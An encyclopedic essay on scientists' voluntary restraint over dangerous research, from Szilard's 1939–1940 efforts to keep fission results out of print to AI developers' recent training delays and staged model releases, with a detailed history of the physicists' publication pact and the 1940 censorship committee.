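# Voluntary restraint by scientists on dangerous research, from the physicists of the 1930s to AI developers today

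## What does it mean for scientists to hold back dangerous research?

Voluntary restraint in science means that researchers choose to forgo, delay or limit dangerous work or its publication when no law requires it. Physicists tried it in the 1930s, when a few of them saw that a nuclear chain reaction might power a bomb. Molecular biologists tried it in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012, and since 2019 several artificial intelligence (AI) developers have withheld models they thought too dangerous to release. Most of those who proposed restraint were prominent in the field they wanted to slow, and they often saw the danger before governments did.

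These attempts involved quite different kinds of restraint. Stopping an experiment and leaving a genetic sequence out of a paper burden different people and prevent different harms.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

The problem starts with dual-use research, which the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines as legitimate research whose knowledge, technologies or products people can use for benevolent or harmful purposes. For example, an experiment might identify the mutations a bird flu virus needs to spread between mammals. Health officials can then watch for those mutations in wild viruses, but someone who wants to start an epidemic can try to add them to a virus.

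This definition is broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary science, so US officials defined a narrower class called "dual-use research of concern", which covers life-sciences work that experts can reasonably expect to produce something a person could misuse, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat. A non-trivial likelihood of that outcome was enough. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) describes this class as a small part of biology whose possible products include materials, methods and technologies as well as published information.

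*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The definition excludes lies and honest mistakes, which do harm in other ways. Information hazards overlap with dual-use research, but each category includes things the other does not. A vial of modified virus is a product of dual-use research but is not information. The dates when a family will be away are hazardous information if a burglar learns them, but they don't come from scientific research.

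Bostrom also distinguished several ways information can do harm, three of which matter for scientists. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable team that hears of a fission bomb may need no further guidance, and even proof that such a bomb is possible helps it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact that is already public. Cutting the methods section from a paper may remove the data hazard but leave the idea hazard. Concealment can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these harms are, so his paper helps describe a danger but cannot show that one exists.

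### Four things that researchers can hold back

Scientists can hold back dangerous research at the earliest stage by not doing the work. They may agree to a moratorium, which temporarily halts a defined class of experiments or development, or a person or group may refuse to take part, often permanently. Either choice can prevent dangerous knowledge from being created, but it also gives up any benefits of the work and may leave no one knowing whether the danger was real.

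Researchers can instead do the work but withhold the results, by delaying a paper, redacting part of it or never submitting it. This is usually called self-censorship when authors or editors do it without a government order. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1939 proposals, which limited access to findings about fission but not the research itself, with those of the biologists of the 1970s, who also asked for a halt to experiments. When a paper is withheld, the researchers and their colleagues still know the result, and a rival laboratory can still discover it.

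Scientists can also withhold the means of doing the research, such as data, biological samples and computer code. A virologist can publish a description of a strain but decline to send it to anyone who asks. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer then has no practical way to get them back. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes letting trusted institutions use sensitive AI systems only through a monitored cloud service, with identity checks and audits, because algorithms and data are easy to copy once they exist.

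The last stage is deployment, which means putting a finished product into use. A company may train a model, study it and decline to sell access to it. It may also choose staged release, gradually offering larger or more capable versions or opening access to more people, with checks between steps. Restraint at this stage protects the public from misuse of the product. It gives much less protection against theft of the weights or accidents inside the company, since the model already exists.

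In general, the earlier researchers stop, the more they can prevent and the more they give up. Many real proposals mix the four.

### Alone, together, or under orders

A chemist who refuses to work on a weapon has no part in making it, whatever anyone else does, but whether her refusal affects the weapon depends on how hard she is to replace. Keeping a discovery secret depends more on what others do. If five laboratories can make the discovery, four achieve little by staying silent once the fifth publishes. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step tends to be taken more often than it should be, which is known as the unilateralist's curse.

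In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. Some developers do hold back on their own. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gaps, they also limit how long a company can wait before its rivals pass it.

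Voluntary restraint also differs from state secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, passed after the Second World War, whole categories of nuclear information were "born secret", meaning that they were classified by default and released only after official review. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets this act beside the biologists' voluntary rules. A physicist who stays silent under such laws is obeying them. Voluntary and state secrecy can follow each other so closely that it is easy to credit one with the other's effects. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), nuclear scientists were withholding significant papers from February 1940, before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that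 built the atomic bomb, introduced state secrecy.

Much restraint falls between free choice and law, because funders, journals and professional bodies attach conditions to things scientists want. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 policy in July, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. A federally funded scientist whose project may meet that definition must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose eligibility for federal life-sciences funds for up to five years. Officials "strongly encouraged" institutions that take no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight and warned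 that failure to do so might affect their eligibility later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. The same experiment can thus be all but forbidden at a federally funded university but left to the scientists' own judgment at a privately funded company.

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that a choice between state control and leaving science alone misses this middle ground. Her examples include community biology laboratories that require members to accept a code of ethics, and NeurIPS, a large AI conference that in 2020 began to require authors to discuss the ethical aspects and social consequences of their work. Researchers who break such rules face no legal penalty, but they can lose a publication or a place to work.

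The AI companies' recent promises have had less backing than that. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026, and on 29 September leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By the end of November, no new laws or real enforcement had followed, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. By then Amodei himself had concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

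### The case for openness

Scientists publish by default, and they have good reasons to. Even the 2024 U.S. policy for overseeing dangerous biology research named free and open communication of research as a continuing government goal.

One reason to publish research is that other people can find the mistakes in a method only if they can read it. Withholding a finding also prevents others from checking whether it is dangerous. If a group withholds a finding because it wrongly believes the work could help a terrorist build a weapon, the field loses the finding and nobody outside the group can object.

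Openness also helps defenders. Work on dangerous pathogens can lead to diagnostic tests, treatments and better disease surveillance, and secrecy keeps the details from the people who would develop these as well as from attackers. This argument is stronger when defenders can act faster than attackers. A software company may fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a new vaccine takes far longer, and until it is ready the published details mainly help attackers.

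Withholding research can also mean losing credit, which matters a good deal to scientists because they build careers on being first. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the early resistance to Szilard's publication moratorium to "credit-hungry physicists". Szilard responded by proposing that journals record when a paper arrived but withhold its text. This protects a scientist's claim to have been first, but it does less for a young researcher who needs published work to get a job.

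The remaining argument concerns public accountability, since people who bear a risk cannot judge work they know nothing about. The standard cautionary example is American nuclear secrecy after 1945, which cut off legitimate research and stifled political debate. When investigators pursued scientists who had lobbied for civilian control, they often denied the scientists' lawyers access to relevant information on grounds of national security. Because that system was permanent and backed by law, it is fairly weak evidence against a three-month delay at a journal. It is more relevant to a company that alone decides what the public may learn about its product.

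However, an editor can release a withheld genetic sequence later but cannot recall it once it is published. This favours waiting when the danger is uncertain and could be very large. It also favours setting an end date, because secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts.

### Three tests

For any attempt at restraint, we can ask whether the participants complied, whether the danger shrank or at least arrived later, and what was lost by holding back.

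Compliance can be hard to verify. Sundaram says only that biologists abided by the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments (which join genetic material from different organisms) "as far as it is possible to know". On Anthropic's delay, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that the company's own documents are the only source for both the original training date and the postponement. The post nonetheless accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the delay also appears in the company's stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

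It is harder to tell whether restraint reduced the danger, because that depends on what would have happened without it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 moratorium, as writing that researchers had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments in the following 33 years "without reported incident". That record is equally consistent with the precautions having worked and with there having been little to prevent. According to Sundaram, scientists at the time already considered direct harm a remote possibility. The value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. Six months is worth having if engineers use it to repair a flaw, but it may leave everyone worse off if only careless people make progress during it.

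Holding back research can mean lost knowledge, stalled careers and benefits that reach patients late. Berg and his colleagues admitted in 1974 that their proposal would mean postponing or even abandoning some worthwhile experiments. A company mainly gives up its lead over competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, and his reputation gains if the sacrifice looks large. The size of the sacrifice still matters for judging a case, because keeping an easy promise doesn't show that scientists would keep one that required them to give up a lot.

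### The main attempts, 1935 to 2026

- 1935: Szilard, then in Britain, seeks to keep work towards a nuclear chain reaction out of general circulation.
- 1939–1940: Szilard urges physicists to stop publishing on fission, and some papers stay out of print.
- 1949: Scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission recommend against developing the hydrogen bomb.
- 1957: Eighteen West German physicists declare that they will take no part in making nuclear weapons.
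- 1974–1975: Biologists defer certain recombinant DNA experiments, then agree on safety rules at Asilomar, California.
- 1981: An American study group proposes that cryptographers voluntarily submit papers for government review before publication.
- 2003: Editors of leading scientific journals agree to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighs their benefit.
- 2012: Influenza researchers pause experiments that make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible.
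- 2019: OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calls for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts.
- 2024: An international group of scientists warns against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.
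- July 2026: Employees of leading AI companies ask for the means to slow AI development deliberately.
- September 2026: The largest AI developers endorse a slower pace, and leading companies sign a voluntary accord.
- November 2026: Anthropic discloses that it has delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

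## What did physicists try to agree in the 1930s, and why did it fail?

In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard and a few friends asked physicists in four countries not to publish their newest findings about uranium. Within days, most of the people they needed in the United States and Britain had promised to comply. The plan collapsed when a team in Paris refused. The historian Spencer Weart, who reconstructed the episode from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), thought the plan had come "within an inch of success".

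The findings concerned neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nuclei of atoms. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few new neutrons. Some of these escape the uranium, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting, so only a fraction cause another fission. That fraction, multiplied by the number of neutrons released, gives the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If the average is below one, the chain reaction dies out. At one it runs steadily, as in a power station, and above one it grows. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, but if it releases 2.5, the modern value, two-fifths are enough. If each fission caused two more, about eighty rounds would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, in far less than a second. At the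 start of 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons fission releases, and without that number physicists could not tell whether a chain reaction was possible.

### A secret patent and a private letter

Szilard began thinking about chain reactions five years before anyone knew of fission. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he was crossing a London street in September 1933 when it struck him that an element that released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed might sustain a chain reaction, and so make an atomic bomb possible. Most physicists would have thought this fanciful. In a speech that same year, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) attributes the speech to his irritation with wild speculation.

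Szilard patented his idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning officials of a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Patent offices normally publish inventions, but a British law of 1907 let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and have them kept secret. Historians differ somewhat over his aim. Weart describes the patent as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and mainly hoped that British officials would take an interest and pay for research. Szilard could have had both aims, but the officials offered no money.

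In 1935 Szilard wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science. They were right about the physics. Wellerstein pointed out to Grace that the patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that Szilard wanted to begin his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. The refusals of 1935 probably did no harm, because there was no dangerous result to withhold.

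### From "Nuts!" to a vote

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in Berlin on 19 December 1938, according to the historian Horst Kant, and their results were published early in 1939. Szilard, then unemployed in New York, took his worries to Columbia University. Enrico Fermi, its leading nuclear physicist, had arrived from Fascist Italy only weeks before, and he responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" He doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

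Szilard's attention turned to Paris after a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake. Hans Halban, a physicist who worked with Frédéric Joliot in Paris, had sent a colleague the words "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". Szilard concluded that Joliot was studying fission and, as scientists traditionally did, keeping quiet until he was ready to publish and claim the credit. In Weart's reconstruction, Szilard's conclusion was a lucky mistake. Joliot began his fission experiments only in late January, after the colleague had left Paris, and nobody knows what Halban was referring to.

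Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 that a chain reaction would be possible if fission released more than one neutron. In some circumstances, he said, this might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He suggested that physicists should perhaps keep the subject out of print, but he made no definite request. He said that nobody in New York had reached a conclusion, and that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand the cable he would send if they did. He also asked for Joliot's opinion.

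Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot as well. He said he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help placing another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team could reasonably infer that Fermi, the most eminent physicist at Columbia, was competing with them and had no part in Szilard's plan.

No cable came, and Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris team, recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. They found that fission does release neutrons, and they hurried to publish. They chose the British journal *Nature* because it printed papers faster than other journals. The journalist Robert Jungk's history of the atomic scientists, *Heller als tausend Sonnen* (1956, published in English as *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*), describes Kowarski travelling to Le Bourget airport on 8 March to watch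 the paper go into the London mailbag.

The Columbia physicists had independently made the same discovery. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They were finishing their papers when German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and they sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. By Jungk's account, Fermi took the danger seriously enough to discuss an atomic bomb with an admiral at the Navy Department on 17 March, but he was not invited back.

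Three days after the papers went to the journal, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to withhold them. Fermi objected that publication was basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion, he said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority's wish. He was outnumbered two to one, so he asked the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

Almost at once they learned of the French paper in *Nature*. Fermi said there was now no secret to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished. He also argued that silence would put pressure on Joliot's group in Paris, because Columbia could read their results but they could not read Columbia's. Fermi was unconvinced but agreed to let George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia, decide, and Pegram took some time to do so.

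### What the telegram of 31 March proposed

Szilard's group did not wait for him. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré physicist and a close friend of Halban, signed a telegram to Paris on 31 March. He reported that the American authors had agreed to delay their papers and asked whether Joliot would do the same. The proposed terms were:

- Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, which would certify who had made a discovery first.
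- Journals would delay printing until it was certain that "no harmful consequences" were to be feared.
- Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the results in manuscript.

Only the first of these was new since 1935. The terms Weart quotes include no end date and no one to decide when the danger had passed. In practice the plan was an embargo on the dictatorships, and the organisers did not approach physicists working in Germany or the Soviet Union.

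By the first days of April the answers stood roughly as follows.

| Person or group | Response |
|---|---|
| Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review* | Joined the effort; could put other authors in touch with the organisers |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain | Said they would support the plan, with *Nature* and the Royal Society likely to follow |
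| Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, then visiting the United States | Went along, with doubts |
| Fermi | Had accepted the vote to delay, but saw no point in continuing |
| Pegram | Undecided |
| Joliot, Halban and Kowarski | Not yet heard from |

Some of this support was half-hearted. Bohr very much doubted that anyone could make a devastating explosive from fission, and he thought it would be hard or impossible to keep important results from military experts. He drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him by cable before publishing, but apparently did not send it right away. Cockcroft wrote that he had thought uranium unlikely to yield anything useful for years, but that under the circumstances no one should take risks. Jungk dates that letter to mid-April, after the French had refused, while Weart says Cockcroft answered promptly. At Columbia, where the plan began,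 the decision was still open.

### Why Joliot refused

The French replied around 5 April. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late, because they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about the work of Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group. They also noted that Szilard's promised cable had never arrived.

On 16 March the news agency, Science Service, confused two discoveries by describing the French result as "a confirmation" of the Washington one. Roberts had seen delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off over the following seconds. These are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French had found the neutrons that fission itself releases. Weart thinks the Paris team very likely saw the agency's report, which made it look as though the secret was out and somebody else had the credit.

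Szilard cabled back the next day that the published work concerned only delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered the same day that his opinion was "to publish now". The mistake alone can't explain his refusal to wait, since his answer stayed the same after Szilard corrected it. Jungk calls the mistake an excuse, because the original news item was so general. The lost credit may still have made the French less willing to wait a second time.

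The French had several other reasons to refuse. They believed that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that industrial power would come much sooner. They were right about the only bomb anyone then had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. They also thought that manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood the importance of chain reactions. Both doubts made silence seem less useful to the French, though Bohr shared them and cooperated anyway.

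Joliot also believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. Fermi held a similar view but had given way when outvoted. Joliot's team also set the principle aside within six months of April, withholding its own fission papers after war broke out in September.

The French also had doubts about who was proposing the pact. As far as they knew, it was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department. Jungk reports that they thought so important a matter should have come through the American Academy of Sciences, and that the telegram reached Paris on 1 April, which made it seem more like a private prank. Weart thinks the French would have found the scheme more plausible coming from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

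The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement. If a rival published while they stayed silent, they would lose credit for the discovery and the secret would be out anyway. That doubt was enough to justify refusing, even for someone who fully accepted Szilard's view of the danger.

The reason that seems strongest to me on the evidence of the participants is money, because it would have survived even perfect compliance.

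A journal's date stamp could protect the team's claim to priority, but the team also wanted publicity to help it raise funds to develop nuclear power. One of its three members told Jungk they knew the press would celebrate the discovery as a victory for French research, and they needed that publicity to win more generous government support. Weart lists the same concern. Szilard offered nothing in his telegram to address it. All of this rests on what the participants remembered years later, when they may have confused one motive with another.

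### What the paper of 22 April set off

The refusal convinced Pegram in New York, who did not know how much support Szilard had gathered elsewhere, that any attempt at secrecy was hopeless. Jungk adds that the physicist Isidor Rabi warned Szilard he would lose his guest place in the Columbia laboratory if he kept opposing publication. Szilard gave in, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

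On 7 April the French sent *Nature* a second paper, which appeared on 22 April. They estimated that each fission released an average of 3.5 neutrons. That was one too high, as Wellerstein told Grace, and the error made a chain reaction look easier than it is. At 3.5 neutrons per fission, fewer than a third need to split another nucleus to sustain the reaction, compared with half at Columbia's estimate of two.

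The paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility, and some of them went to their governments. In Britain, George P. Thomson decided to warn the authorities and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office on 24 April, two days after publication. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences about uranium at around this time, though Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them.

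Weart judged that Szilard's effort had "failed disastrously", since publication had led to officially supported research in at least two countries. The paper of 22 April can't have been the only cause. The March paper had already revealed that fission releases neutrons, and by Jungk's account the German education ministry held its first uranium meeting on 30 April, which left only eight days for the later paper to have an effect. But the experiment was hard, requiring ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and only the groups in Paris and New York were then attempting it. Silence from both might have delayed the German letters by months.

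A successful pact might have slowed the Allies as well as Germany, which never built a bomb. Thomson later chaired the British committee that reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Wellerstein told Grace that this work, rather than anything Szilard started, was the real impetus for the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein still considers the campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists used to thinking about security and prepared the way for the censorship of 1940.

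### Could twelve people have prevented the bomb?

Szilard's plan would have kept results from German physicists. People still repeat a much larger claim, that physicists on both sides could have stopped the bomb altogether. It comes from Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in Germany's wartime uranium research. In his book, Jungk quotes Heisenberg as saying that in the summer of 1939, twelve people could still have prevented the building of atomic bombs by agreeing among themselves.

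Jungk says only that Heisenberg made this remark later, and gives no date, occasion or source. He then adds his own judgment that Heisenberg and Fermi were surely among the twelve, that they should have taken the first step, and that their political and moral imagination failed them. In June 1958 a reviewer in The Spectator doubted whether this was fair to the men concerned.

There is some reason to think Heisenberg said something of the kind. On 17 November 1956 he sent Jungk a list of corrections, printed in Heisenberg (1956), *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*. He even pointed out that Jungk had named the wrong English novelist. He corrected the account of his meeting with Fermi in the summer of 1939, which comes immediately before the quotation, but did not dispute the quotation itself. This only weakly supports the exact words. One of Jungk's interviewees later complained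 of quotes that were "the direct opposite" of what he had said, according to *Brighter than a Thousand Suns (book)*, an online encyclopaedia article.

The correction itself weakens the claim more. Heisenberg remembered the meeting, at the house of the physicist Samuel Goudsmit in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but did not remember Fermi mentioning uranium. He wrote that he had certainly not seriously considered at the time that atomic weapons might play a part in the coming war, and wondered whether he had repressed the thought out of fear. So by his own account, one of the two men supposed to begin the agreement did not have the problem clearly in mind. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 commonly thought a weapon was too distant to explore its significance carefully, and expected the next generation to build it if anyone did.

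Heisenberg visited Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen in the autumn of 1941 and, according to his second letter, of January 1957, asked whether all physicists might agree not to work on atomic bombs. He thought the moment was favourable because a bomb was possible but would take an enormous effort. If it had been easy, he reasoned, physicists could not have prevented it, but as things stood they could truthfully tell their governments that a bomb would probably come too late for the war. Bohr thought it was hopeless to try to influence what physicists did in each country.

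Heisenberg himself conceded the main objection, which was that the United States had far better prospects of building a bomb, so a promise by both sides not to build one was indirectly, "if one wants to exaggerate the point, a proposition in favor of Hitler". He also warned that his memory of the wording could not be accurate.

Heisenberg may not have asked the question at all. The physicist Klaus Gottstein, who knew Heisenberg and defended him in a 2016 article, says that Bohr broke off the conversation as soon as he realized it was about nuclear weapons, and that Jungk described a discussion Heisenberg had only intended to have. This conflicts with Heisenberg's own letter, in which he asks the question and Bohr answers. Bohr came away suspecting that Heisenberg wanted to recruit him for a German bomb project.

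By the summer of 1939, the figure of twelve was already too low. Five physicists at Columbia and three in Paris had published measurements of the neutrons from fission. Thomson in Britain and Joos, Harteck and Groth in Germany had moved to alert their governments. According to Jungk, Wilhelm Hanle also signed Joos's letter. That makes thirteen people, not counting Heisenberg.

Governments were also involved by then. Six German physicists attended the ministry meeting of 30 April, where they discussed using fission to power engines rather than to make bombs and decided to begin experiments. Officials required them to keep silent, but one of them, Josef Mattauch, described the meeting that same evening to Siegfried Flügge, a colleague of Hahn's. Flügge thought it was dangerous to hide such an important development from the world, so he published a detailed article on chain reactions in July.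 According to Jungk, physicists in America wrongly concluded that the Nazis must know a great deal more if they allowed this much into print. The German army's research office called a second meeting of nuclear physicists that summer.

Twelve people in 1939 also could not have known exactly what to forbid, because the two routes that led to working bombs emerged only in the spring of 1940. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, worked out that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that splits readily, to make an explosive. Louis Turner, at Princeton, predicted that a reactor would produce another fissionable element, later named plutonium. A pledge never to build a bomb could in principle have covered both routes, but it would have had to bind people who had not yet thought of them.

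Above all, the two sides no longer trusted each other. Jungk writes that physicists in America did not simply talk to their German colleagues because they could not be sure Hitler's government would leave those colleagues any choice. Events soon justified that doubt. German Army Ordnance drafted Heisenberg in September 1939, and within three months he had sent it a secret two-part survey of the prospects for fission, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Fission research*. His friend and collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said after the war that being a family had not been enough for physicists. He said they might have needed to be an international order with disciplinary power over its members, though he doubted whether modern science allowed such a thing.

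A small group had a better chance of agreeing in February 1939, when only two laboratories were looking for the neutrons from fission and neither had published. Even then, Szilard, Fermi and Joliot could only have agreed to keep quiet about a result that another well-equipped laboratory might find independently.

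## Did the physicists' self-censorship of 1940 work?

In June 1940, fourteen months after Joliot's refusal ended Szilard's plan, American physicists began withholding sensitive work on uranium fission from their journals. No law required this, but nearly everyone complied. They probably kept nothing decisive from Germany, though. A young Soviet physicist noticed the missing papers and correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

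Physicists in France, Britain and Germany had already stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. Physicists in neutral countries, which still included the United States and the Soviet Union, published almost as freely as before.

### Four withheld papers and one that got out

Szilard first hoped that the government would take charge. In the autumn of 1939, after an appeal he had organised with Albert Einstein, President Roosevelt appointed a small committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard raised secrecy with Briggs and suggested a special fund to supplement the salaries of the young physicists who stood to lose most from secrecy. He thought it wrong to ask people who had not yet made a name to give up publishing unpaid. According to Weart, the committee remained almost inactive. When it met in late April 1940,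 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the uranium scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

Szilard had already begun by withholding his own work. In February he finished a long paper of calculations showing a strong possibility that a nuclear reactor could work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

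The next result was a measurement by Fermi and Anderson showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made graphite a promising material for a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the figure out of print, and by his account Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram, who had judged secrecy hopeless in 1939, reconsidered and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi did. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, records that news of the result reached Roosevelt's military aide in a letter of 15 May.

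Later that month Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Turner worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and become uranium-239, which would decay into element 93, now called neptunium, and then into element 94, now called plutonium. He expected plutonium to split as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium far more easily than anyone can separate the two forms of uranium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own reactor paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his.

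The journal's issue of 15 June then carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first and most essential step of Turner's route, and physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and, in Weart's account, did not see what their work had to do with fission, so they were not defying anyone by publishing. Asking physicists to withhold dangerous results could not stop this kind of leak, because they did not know their result was dangerous. Preventing it required someone who knew the fission work to read papers from neighbouring fields before they went to press.

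### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academy of Sciences that advised on scientific matters. He had recently joined the Academy, and Szilard and Eugene Wigner had talked to him at length about secrecy. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June, when Breit also started writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

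The council set up a "Reference Committee" to cover every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. The other members were Briggs, Pegram, Wigner, Harold Urey and Jesse Beams. The procedure was simple:

1. An editor who doubted whether a paper was safe to print sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman.
2. Breit usually posted copies to the members of his subcommittee, who sent back their comments.
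3. He told the editor whether to publish.
4. Innocuous papers went to press. Sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers.
5. After the danger had passed, Breit expected to publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

Weart slightly overstates the case when he describes this as a system that physicists ran with no government participation, because Briggs headed both a federal bureau and the president's uranium committee. But neither Briggs nor Breit could order an editor to do anything, and Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary".

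The war did most to change people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The United States would not enter the war for another eighteen months, but France had just collapsed.

The war had also removed American physicists' main competitors. In 1939 a physicist in New York who withheld a result could expect to lose the credit to Joliot's group in Paris. By the summer of 1940 French, British and German physicists were no longer publishing on fission, and Joliot's colleagues Halban and Kowarski had escaped to England. An American who held back a paper was then unlikely to lose credit to a European.

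The request now came from the country's leading scientific academy rather than from two refugees. Because the editors had agreed to it, the plan no longer depended on persuading every author. Fermi still thought secrecy absurd in the spring of 1940, but the plan could now go ahead without his agreement.

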